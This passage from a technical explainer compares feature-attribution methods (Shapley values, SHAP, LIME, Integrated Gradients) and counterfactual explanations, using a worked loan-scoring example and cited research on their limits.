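The sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For utilisation, only the four sets that contain short history contribute to the sum. Their fractions are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2, so utilisation's attribution is half of 4, or 2.

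Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted additive fit like LIME's produces exactly the Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula instead of depending on a width that the user picks. With four factors, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. The full record and the reference record get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both scores and guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee called the resulting algorithm Kernel SHAP.

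Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in the loan model because it only adds up products of different factors. They can differ in other models. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the straight path from the reference to the input, so it sets the output. The Shapley value gives each number half because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

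Integrated Gradients changes all the factors together and gradually, whereas the Shapley method changes them one at a time, each in a single step. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the two methods are still related. If one splits each factor's change into small pieces and computes Shapley values with each piece as a separate player, the total for each factor approaches its Integrated Gradients value as the pieces shrink.

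### Why 4 and 2 are both correct

The loan model now has several attributions, all computed without error.

| Method | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 13.5 |
| LIME with σ = 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 |

Suppose two business partners earn £4,000 on a job that needs both of them. If they divide the money equally, each gets £2,000, but the firm would have lost the whole £4,000 if either had stayed at home. A partner's share of the earnings is therefore different from the amount the firm would lose without that partner.

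The gradient of 4 for utilisation corresponds to the effect of its absence. In this model it predicts even a large change correctly, because the score changes linearly with any one factor when the others stay fixed. Bringing utilisation down to the reference level lowers the score by 4 for applicants with a short history and by 0 for everyone else, so utilisation's share of 2 matches neither effect. The two measures also rank the factors differently, with delinquency first by share but third by slope, behind short history and utilisation.

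Completeness forces some attributions to differ from the effect of correcting a factor alone. Correcting either short history or utilisation alone removes 4 points, but the two together account for only 4 points. Any list that sums to 9.5 therefore has to give at least one of them less than its full effect. Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this sort of mismatch in proofs about what attributions can reveal about changed inputs.

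### The axioms, and what each one rules out

Supporters of the Shapley value often argue that it is the only fair division. They base this claim on four axioms. The first is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two factors that make the same difference to the score whichever other factors are present. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for a factor that never makes any difference. Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. When the two scores are simply added, this is called additivity. One can therefore explain the delinquency and utilisation parts of the loan score separately and add the results.

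Every other rule breaks at least one axiom, as three alternatives for the loan model show.

| Rule | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilisation | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Always switch history before utilisation | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | Symmetry |
| Drop in score from correcting each factor alone | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | Completeness |
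| Split the total equally among factors with any effect | 2.375 | 2.375 | 2.375 | 2.375 | Linearity |

Lundberg and Lee tried to assume fewer properties. They listed three and argued that symmetry followed from them, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that it does not. Local accuracy is Lundberg and Lee's name for completeness, and missingness means that an absent factor gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a factor's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall. Switching the factors in one fixed order has all three properties but gives a different answer from the Shapley value, as the second row of the table illustrates.

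Critics object most to the linearity axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes game theorists who called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Kumar and colleagues accept that it makes sense for a model that is a sum, where the attributions reduce to familiar coefficients. It also suits a forest of decision trees, whose prediction is an average over the trees. But for a model that multiplies several independent factors, each with an average of zero, they show that the Shapley value produces the same equal split that looked absurd for an additive model. Every factor gets an equal share of the output, even if one person's value for one factor is enormous and the rest are small.

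The axioms also don't single out one method once factors can take intermediate values, because Integrated Gradients satisfies all four as well. To single out one method, Sundararajan and Najmi had to add further requirements, such as proportionality. If a score depends only on the sum of the factors and the reference is zero, proportionality requires each factor's attribution to be proportional to its value. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at the values 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46, and so fails the requirement. It is hard to see why that division would be unfair to a loan applicant. The axioms help readers understand what a list of attributions means, but they are a weaker reason to prefer one list over another.

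### What replaces an absent factor

So far, an absent factor has taken its value from one reference record. SHAP usually compares the person with a population instead, so the attributions sum to the difference between the person's score and the average score. For the additive parts of a model, a factor's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average value. If 20% of the population has a delinquency, the applicant's delinquency gets 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points. If 60% has recent inquiries, the inquiries get 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point. The more common a problem is, the less it explains an applicant's difference from the average. The choice of population can also change which factor ranks first, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found for a simulated credit applicant in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

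A harder choice is where to get values for the absent factors, because factors in real records are correlated. Computing v(S) requires averaging the score over possible values of the absent factors. Independent replacement draws these values from the whole population, regardless of the factors that are present. Conditional replacement draws them from people who match the applicant on the factors that are present. If the applicant is 20 and the length of their credit history is absent, independent replacement will sometimes fill in 15 years, whereas conditional replacement will fill in a year or two. Papers call the Shapley values from independent replacement "marginal" or "interventional", and those from conditional replacement "conditional" or "observational". The two methods give the same attributions if the factors are statistically independent, but otherwise their attributions generally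 differ, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

SHAP helped to blur the distinction. Lundberg and Lee defined its values with conditional replacement but approximated them with independent replacement, because conditional averages are difficult to obtain. Other researchers then tried to bring the approximation closer to the definition. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that this was a mistake because SHAP values should have been defined with independent replacement in the first place.

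Their argument depends on an example with two duplicate factors. In credit terms, suppose a lender receives delinquency flags A and B from two credit bureaus. The flags always agree, and half of all borrowers have them. The lender's model uses only flag A and adds 3 points if it is present, so the average score is 1.5. An applicant with both flags scores 3, which leaves 1.5 points above the average to explain.

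With independent replacement, revealing flag B never changes the expected score, because the model does not use it. Flag A gets all 1.5 points. With conditional replacement, the presence of flag B implies that flag A is present too, so revealing flag B first raises the expected score from 1.5 to 3. Whichever flag is revealed first therefore gets all 1.5 points.

| How absent factors get their values | Flag A (the model uses it) | Flag B (the model ignores it) |
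|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second row does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v(S), the average score given what is known, and that average changes with flag B. The axiom's guarantee covers only the game defined by v, not the lender's model.

### The argument over conditional replacement

Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the model's output. To find out what an input does, they set it by hand and leave the others unchanged, as in an experiment, which leads to independent replacement. The argument needs no assumptions about what causes what among borrowers, because it concerns only the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out a practical danger of conditional replacement. An auditor checking that a lender's model ignores a forbidden factor could find a large attribution for it and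 wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of the ten available factors, they found that conditional replacement gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

They also found that conditional replacement can give every factor the same attribution when data are sparse, regardless of the model. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or card balance, revealing any one of these identifies the applicant, so whichever factor comes first is credited with the entire difference in the score. Each factor comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders makes their attributions equal. Matching on similar values instead of identical ones prevents this, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as similar.

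The argument against independent replacement is that it often produces impossible records, such as the 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, and the model's output for them has little relevance. This argument appears in both *shapr* and Kumar and colleagues. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, one factor is the product of two others, so nearly every independent draw violates that relationship.

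Some investigators want to give credit to a factor the model does not use. For example, a lender may leave race out of its model but include postcode, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information. An attribution based on independent replacement will always give race zero. Kumar and colleagues describe a line of work based on the view that an audit should detect this kind of indirect influence.

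They don't think conditional replacement is a good solution, though, and call the choice a catch-22. One reason is that the result depends on which factors the analyst lists. Suppose the combination of short history and high utilisation, which accounts for 4 points, is so rare that knowing about only one of them barely changes the expected score. Conditional replacement then gives each factor 2 points. If the analyst also lists an exact duplicate of utilisation, short history rises to 2.67 points, while utilisation and its duplicate get 0.67 each. The model's output for every real person is the same in both cases, so two auditors studying the same lender could report different numbers because one of them included a redundant column.

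Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves out independent replacement. Chen and colleagues favour independent replacement when the goal is to explain the model, and tested both on loans from the lending site LendingClub. Changing the factors that independent replacement ranked highest lowered applicants' predicted risk of default far more than changing those the conditional version ranked highest. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because the test measured how the model responds to changed inputs, as independent replacement does.

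Independent replacement is better suited to a refused applicant who asks what the lender's model did, because an explanation of a refusal should not cite a flag that the model never used. Its weakness is that it creates impossible records, though the analyst can remove some of the worst. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, credit limit and utilisation as a single block and always replace them together, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. This does not help with factors that are merely correlated, such as age and length of history. Conditional replacement is more suitable for an investigator looking for stand-ins for race, who is asking about borrowers as well as the model.

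### Computing cost and sampling error

A gradient takes one calculation, and Integrated Gradients usually takes a few hundred at most. LIME runs the model once for each altered copy of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

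Exact Shapley values take much more computation, because the number of sets S doubles with each additional factor. Fifteen factors have 32,768 sets, so filling in the absent factors from 100 people takes about 3.3 million runs of the model for one applicant. Thirty factors have more than a billion sets. Special algorithms use the structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly, but for other models analysts usually estimate the values by sampling. Conditional replacement adds more work, because the analyst has to estimate how the absent factors are distributed for every set of present ones.

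Sampling orders introduces error only into the attributions of factors that interact. Suppose an analyst estimates the loan model's Shapley values from ten random orders instead of all 24. Delinquency and inquiries come out at exactly 3 and 2.5 every time. Utilisation gets 4 points in each order where it follows short history, so if that happens in seven of the ten, its estimate is 2.8 and it ranks above inquiries. In about one run in three, either utilisation or short history will overtake inquiries in this way, although both rank below it on the exact values. Checking completeness does not reveal the error, because the attributions from each order add up to 9.5, and so does their average.

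The same thing happens with realistic models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a neural network that confidently refused one applicant in a German credit dataset. Rerunning the same explanation procedure produced substantially different lists of the main factors. Such differences can arise even when the model and prediction stay the same, because the software uses random sampling. The study used 100 background records, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. It also found that measures based on attribution size could look stable while the top-ranked factors changed.

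This kind of instability is a fault, since there is one model, one applicant and one set of exact values. A lender could fix it by repeating the calculation with larger samples until the leading factors stop changing, though this takes more computing.

### Attributions across retrained models

When a lender retrains its model on the same data, the new model can be just as accurate as the old one but weigh the factors differently, because training usually involves random choices. If the two models' attributions differ, each may still be faithful to its own model.

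Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured how much this matters for credit. They trained 100 models to predict default, using 2005 records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models had identical settings but different random seeds, and they performed almost equally well. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 factors by their total absolute SHAP values across all the accounts tested.

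The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed across the 100 models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and an indicator for payments eight months late ranked last in all of them. The middle ranks varied more. An indicator that a customer had carried a balance in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Even so, Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.9775 across all the factors.

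A high overall figure like this can hide disagreement about the most important factors, as a study outside credit shows. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared several kinds of model that used 47 factors. Rankings from different kinds of model correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, largely because all the models agreed that most factors barely matter. The study then compared only the top five factors in each ranking, dividing the number that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged only 0.44 between different kinds of model. Between training runs of the same kind of model, it was about 0.8 for two methods based on decision trees but only 0.38 for a neural network, so two runs of the network typically shared two or three of their top five factors.

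Lin and Wang conclude that lenders should be careful about giving applicants a reason whose rank is unstable. Their evidence doesn't directly show how stable one applicant's reasons would be, because they ranked factors by totals over many accounts, which average out much of the variation that one person would see. A factor may also rank 30th overall because it affects few people, yet be the main reason for a particular refusal. To find out whether retraining would change that person's reasons, the lender would have to explain the same record with each of the retrained models and compare the lists.

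## Why an attribution does not say what a change would do

A lender could compute an attribution exactly, find that it persists every time the model is retrained, and still mislead an applicant about what to change. In the loan model, the attribution differs from the effect of a change only in size. Utilisation's Shapley value is 2, while correcting utilisation lowers the score by 4, so both numbers indicate that the applicant's current utilisation raises the score. In other models, an attribution can also give the wrong direction for the effect of a change.

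People commonly rely on the sign of an attribution to tell which way a factor moves the model's output. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical paper that explains predicted risks with Shapley values, interprets a positive attribution as meaning that the factor generally increases the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, without more knowledge of the model, this reading is unreliable for SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any similar method. They posted the result in December 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

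### A favourable factor that makes things worse

Suppose a model computes a risk score from one factor, x, the number of credit accounts an applicant has open. The scale puts the population average at 0. The formula, from a family of examples in Bilodeau and colleagues, is

f(x) = x² − x

The score is lowest at x = 0.5 and rises on either side, so this model treats both very few and very many accounts as risky.

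The applicant has x = 1 and a score of 0. The reference population consists of two equally likely values, −0.8 and 0.8, with scores of 1.44 and −0.16. Their average score is 0.64. Because there is only one factor, completeness requires it to receive the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give it an attribution of 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

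The negative attribution means that the number of accounts put this applicant's risk below average, but only because the person with very few accounts pulls the average up. An applicant who took this as encouragement to open more accounts would do worse, since the score at 1.1 is 0.11. Closing some would help, since the score at 0.9 is −0.09.

Learning to read the sign backwards would not help either, as two more models show.

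| Model | Score at −0.8 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | 1.44 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.64 | Score rises |
| 0.64 − 0.64x | 1.152 | 0.128 | 0 | −0.64 | Score falls |
| x² − x, altered only around −0.8 | −1.12 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.64 | Score rises |

The straight line has the same attribution as x² − x but responds in the opposite way. Near the applicant, the altered curve responds exactly as x² − x does, but its attribution has the opposite sign. An applicant who knows only the attribution cannot tell which model the lender uses.

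### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues frame the problem as a test between two competing descriptions of how the model behaves near a person's record, such as "raising this factor raises the score" and "raising this factor lowers the score". An investigator uses the attributions to choose between them by some rule, which can be as complicated as the investigator likes and can involve chance.

The rule is measured by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule's answer is "raises" when the score rises, and specificity is the probability that its answer is "lowers" when the score falls. Each is the worst case over all models whose score moves in that direction. An investigator who ignored the attributions and answered "raises" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for random guessing at any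 percentage.

The theorem is that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a total above 1. It requires the class of possible models to be rich enough that one can alter a model far from the person's record without altering it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The reference population must also include records outside the neighbourhood that the two descriptions are about.

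The proof needs only models that add up separate parts, one for each factor.

1. By linearity, each factor's attribution is what it would get if its own part were the whole model.
2. By completeness, that equals the part's value for this person minus its average value over the reference population.
3. The model's behaviour near the person fixes the first of these two terms. The second also depends on the part's values far away, and one can set those freely.
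4. One can therefore build a model with either behaviour and any list of attributions.
5. Take two models with opposite behaviours and identical attributions. The rule sees the same list both times, so if it answers "raises" with probability p, it is right with probability p about one model and 1 − p about the other. The total is 1, and a worst case over all models cannot be better.

The alteration around −0.8 in the table is a small example of step 3. Looking at all the factors' attributions together still doesn't show what a change would do, because the two models can match on every one.

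The theorem does not cover the gradient or LIME, which are not complete. The gradient gives the right answer to the investigator's question if the change is small enough, and how small it must be depends on how sharply the model curves. For x² − x at x = 1, the slope is 1, which gives the right direction for opening or closing a few accounts. But it predicts that lowering x by 1.2 would lower the score by 1.2, when the score would rise from 0 to 0.24.

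Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks that had not been designed to defeat attribution methods. The recourse task was to determine whether raising or lowering a factor would move the output in the desired direction. The spurious-factor task was to determine whether the output responded to a factor at all. The gradient and LIME did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on some tests, as one would expect of methods that examine the model's behaviour near the input, but every method failed on others.

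Those failures matter for anyone trying to avoid the theorem by designing a method that breaks its assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal parts, satisfies neither. It uses its scores only to compare parts with each other, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and their total is meaningless. Both methods fall outside the theorem, but a method that returned random numbers would too, so they still need separate evidence that they predict the effects of changes.

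### A deciding factor with a value of zero

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang used logic to reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values. They begin with sets of factors that guarantee a decision, meaning that if the person's values for those factors stay fixed, the model gives the same decision whatever values the other factors take. A set is minimal if removing any factor from it breaks this guarantee. They call a factor relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

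*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that an irrelevant factor can have a non-zero Shapley value, that it can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant factor can have a value of zero. The smallest example comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. With one choice of its adjustable number, the model has these outputs:

| Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Output |
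|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person has a 1 for both factors and an output of 1. Factor 1 alone guarantees that output, so changing factor 2 does nothing. If all four records are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing factor 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after factor 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so factor 1 gets a Shapley value of 0. Factor 2 adds 0.5 when revealed first and nothing when revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25.

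The cause is the same as in the theorem. The two outputs in the rows where factor 1 is 0 determine the attributions, and one can choose those outputs to give almost any attributions without changing the rows where factor 1 is 1.

The loan model has a milder version of the problem. An applicant with a short history and high utilisation but no delinquency or inquiries scores 4 and is approved. Having no delinquency or inquiries guarantees approval, because the other two factors add at most 4 points. The short history and high utilisation are therefore irrelevant in Marques-Silva and Huang's sense. The table gives the Shapley values for the score and for the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, if all 16 possible records are equally likely.

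| Factor | Relevant to the approval | Shapley value for the score | Shapley value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delinquency | Yes | −1.5 | −0.23 |
| No inquiries | Yes | −1.25 | −0.23 |
| Short history | No | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| High utilisation | No | 1.5 | 0.14 |

Attributing the score ranks a short history above the absence of inquiries, even though the approval would stand whatever the history. Attributing the decision instead corrects the ranking but still assigns some importance to irrelevant factors.

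Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for misrankings in two decision trees published by others, one that classifies patients by age and symptoms and one that judges whether fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant factor had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%) and 82 of the 486 possible fruits (16.8%). For five decision diagrams, a related kind of model that they built from public datasets, the share was between 11.5% and 33.3%. These calculations treat every combination of values as equally likely, so the percentages for the trees describe possible records, not the patients a clinic would see.

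### The replies to Marques-Silva and Huang

Huang and Marques-Silva report being criticized for using artificial examples. They answer partly with the published trees and partly by arguing that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. They were also criticized for treating class labels as numbers. Marques-Silva and colleagues responded with a model whose output varies continuously and reported that its Shapley values are misleading too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved that misrankings occur in yes-or-no models with any number of factors.

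A more serious criticism is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. The approved applicant's short history and high utilisation have positive attributions because they did push towards a refusal, even though the applicant got the loan. Relevance identifies what secured the approval. An applicant who wants to know which parts of the record to protect needs relevance, but the push towards a refusal is also a fact about the model.

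Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot think of any meaning for the numbers that would not mislead people when a factor that settles the outcome gets 0 and a factor that does nothing gets the largest value. They quote early advocates of the method, who promised that a factor without influence would get a contribution of 0. They have a good case. In the four-row example, a reader who takes the 0 to mean "no effect" is wrong, since changing factor 1 would move the output from 1 to 1.5. The value still correctly gives the average change in the expected output as an investigator learns the person's record one factor at a time, but few refused applicants have any use for that quantity.

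The critics propose a modified Shapley value. Marques-Silva and colleagues still average over orders, but they score a set of factors 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not, much as a coalition of voters either wins or loses. Irrelevant factors then always get 0. For the original refused applicant in the loan model, the sets that guarantee the refusal contain the short history, the high utilisation and at least one other problem. Short history and utilisation get 5/12 each, while delinquency and inquiries get 1/12 each. The ordinary Shapley values of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 put delinquency first. The modified version reverses the order, which agrees with what happens when the applicant corrects one entry.

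Checking the guarantee can require reasoning about every possible record, so Marques-Silva and colleagues check it only against a sample of records. "Guarantees" then means "has no counterexample in the sample". They compared the new values with SHAP's on common datasets, using 50 records from each table of data and 20 images of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings of the leading factors. This shows how much the choice of game matters, but not which ranking is more useful. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies related measures for database queries, considers alternatives based on counting the minimal sets of each size. It finds that the count is intractable for nearly every interesting kind of classifier. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still criticise the standard method,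 giving Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

### How much a worst case matters

The theorem concerns guarantees, so a lender can reasonably object that its own model is unlike those in the proof, provided it can say what its model is like. If the model only adds up its factors, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, then dividing a factor's attribution by the difference between the person's value and the average gives that coefficient, which predicts the effect of any change exactly. The theorem does not apply to a points formula of this kind, without interactions, because changing a straight line in one place changes it elsewhere too.

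In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examined how simple a model has to be for an explanation of its output to be informative. If someone knows what kind of model is in use and has seen its output for one person, many functions still fit what they know. An explanation rules some of these out, but Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining functions are less complex as a group. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well some function in the group can fit random noise.

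By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees unless they are shallow, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions unless the slopes and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single records fail on complex models, where people most need them. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or smooth a model is, or vouch for an explanation throughout a region around the record. For x² − x, someone who knew that the slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of x could safely use the gradient to predict whether a change in x of less than half a unit would raise or lower the output.

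Strongly correlated factors, such as two measures of late payment, are a problem even for simple models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that equally accurate models may rely on either factor, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same from one model to another, and still put every pair of factors in order. The paper includes a computer-checked proof in Lean. It proposes averaging attributions over many models, which gives stable results but leaves the correlated factors tied. A lender that uses a single model would then be explaining its decision with an average over many models, although only one made the decision.

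Another objection is that people use attributions for other things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces failures like these to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. An attribution of −0.64 correctly measures how the applicant's score differs from the average, and an analyst who wants to know that need not worry about the theorem. Attributions can also help people decide where to look for a fault. For example, LIME drew attention to the message headers in newsgroup posts, and someone can then remove the headers to see what the model does.

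Analysts often average the size of a factor's SHAP values over many people and discard the factor if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a factor can have a SHAP value of 0 for every realistic record even though the model clearly depends on it. This can happen because the calculation also uses unrealistic records, where the model's outputs can hide the dependence. The paper proposes including the SHAP values for those unrealistic records in the average.

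Attributions can also mislead someone who uses them to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another variable. Suppose card balances are higher just before payday, and a lender records different customers' balances on different days of the month. The model could use the date to adjust the balance. The date would then get an attribution, even though customers default at the same rate whichever day the lender records their balance. The attribution is right about the model, but an investigator could easily mistake the date for a risk factor.

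### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler way to find out what a change would do, which is to choose the changes that matter and run the model on them. In the loan model, this takes five runs, one for the actual record and one for each corrected factor. Exact Shapley values take 16 runs and do not show what each correction would do. For x² − x, running the model at 1 and 1.1 is enough to show that a few more accounts would raise the score.

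An attribution can give the same answer if the analyst chooses the reference to suit the question. If the reference is the applicant's own record with only utilisation corrected, completeness means that the whole 4-point difference is attributed to utilisation. But the attribution is then just the difference between two runs of the model.

To query a model directly, an investigator has to specify a change. "Does utilisation matter?" is too vague to test, but "Would the lender approve this record if utilisation were 40%?" takes one run to answer. Testing a claim about a range of changes takes more runs. The investigator could draw changes at random from the range and check that the score moves in the expected direction. If 299 draws turn up no exception, the investigator can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of the range. The number of draws needed does not depend on how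 many factors the model has, and it is far fewer than the 5,000 runs that LIME used for one explanation. But the exceptions might still include the change that a particular applicant makes.

Ruling out exceptions takes many more model runs. If a model has 15 factors with 20 possible values each, 285 runs cover every change to a single factor. Covering changes to two factors at once takes another 37,905, and covering every combination would take about 33 quintillion. With continuous factors, even a fine grid leaves gaps, so the investigator also needs some limit on how fast the score can change between grid points.

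Querying a model directly also requires access to it. A lender can easily run its own model thousands of times, but a refused applicant usually has one decision and a letter. So it is mostly lenders, and auditors with access, who can do this on applicants' behalf. Unrealistic records are a problem here too, since the model will score any record it receives.

The negative results of Günther and colleagues extend to counterfactual explanations, which report the model's output for a changed input. Unless there is some limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, knowing that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval does not establish what would happen at £44,000 or even £46,000. The statement about £45,000 is still true, and an applicant who can reach exactly that income with the rest of the record unchanged can use it without knowing how the model behaves elsewhere.

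## Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision

To run a model on a changed record, someone must first choose the change. A refused applicant knows the outcome they want but not which change would produce it. Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations search for that change and give it to people as the explanation of a decision, whether or not the decision was in their favour.

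Wachter and colleagues wanted the explanation to help a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one. For example, if a borrower who earns £46,000 reads that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, she has found an error in the lender's file. Explaining the model's inner workings would be hard, since even the small neural network that the researchers trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights.

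### The objective and the search

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two records. The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, and λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. The search has five steps.

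1. Choose y′ and fill in x′ with random values.
2. Keep λ fixed and adjust x′ in small steps that reduce the total.
3. If the output is still too far from y′, raise λ and repeat step 2.
4. Once the output is close enough, store x′ and start again from other random values, because a search that only goes downhill can stop in a dip that isn't the lowest.
5. Report the best of the stored records. The others can serve as alternatives.

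Training a neural network uses the same kind of calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the records, so the software that trained the model can usually run the search too.

A small example shows why λ has to rise. Suppose an applicant's score is 10, the target is 6, and each unit of change lowers the score by 1. With λ at 1, the total is lowest after 3.5 units of change, which leaves the score at 6.5. With λ at 50, it is lowest after 3.99 units, which leaves the score at 6.01. Some shortfall remains however high λ is set. When Wachter and colleagues set a target risk of 0.5 for people in a diabetes dataset, their counterfactuals reached 0.51. A lender using this method should aim slightly past its cutoff and then run the model on the result to confirm the approval.

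### How the distance measure decides what is small

The formula needs some way to compare, say, £5,000 of income with two years of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, after dividing each by the factor's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £10,000, so a raise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would be about £25,000 here, mostly because of the one high earner.

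Minimizing the sum of absolute changes instead of squared ones also affects how many factors change. Suppose each unit of change in factor A removes 2 points, each unit in factor B removes 1, and the applicant has to lose 10 points. Changing A by 5 units and leaving B the same gives the smallest sum of absolute changes. The smallest sum of squared changes comes from changing A by 4 units and B by 2, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

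Wachter and colleagues tried different distance measures on their neural network, which predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one student whose predicted grade was below average, they searched for the closest record with an average predicted grade.

| Record | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Student's actual record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
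| Closest by squared changes in raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Closest by squared changes, adjusted for each factor's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Closest by absolute changes divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers are for the same network and student. In raw units, a one-point change in grade average counts no more than a one-point change in exam score, although grades vary over a much narrower range. The result is a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4.

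The search also produced fractional and negative values for race, which the dataset codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. Both black students in their examples then got a counterfactual that changed their race to white, whichever distance measure the search used. The network's predictions for these students therefore depended on race.

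### Three ways to reverse one refusal

In the loan model, 13 of the 16 possible records lead to approval, so the refused applicant has 13 valid counterfactuals. Most of them correct more than they need to. Fernández-Loría and colleagues count a set of changes as an explanation only if it alters the decision and no part of it would do so alone. Exactly three sets of corrections qualify:

| Corrected factors | New score |
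|---|---|
| High utilisation | 5.5 |
| Short history | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 |

Three minimal changes would reverse the refusal, because a refusal requires a short history, high utilisation and at least one other problem. Correcting either the history or the utilisation is enough. The third change is to correct both of the other problems, since this applicant has both and either one is enough to meet the last condition.

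Most decisions that depend on a combination of facts have several counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a fraud system that flags a card payment made abroad at a casino. If the system would have ignored both a casino payment at home and an ordinary purchase abroad, then the location and the type of purchase each explain the flag.

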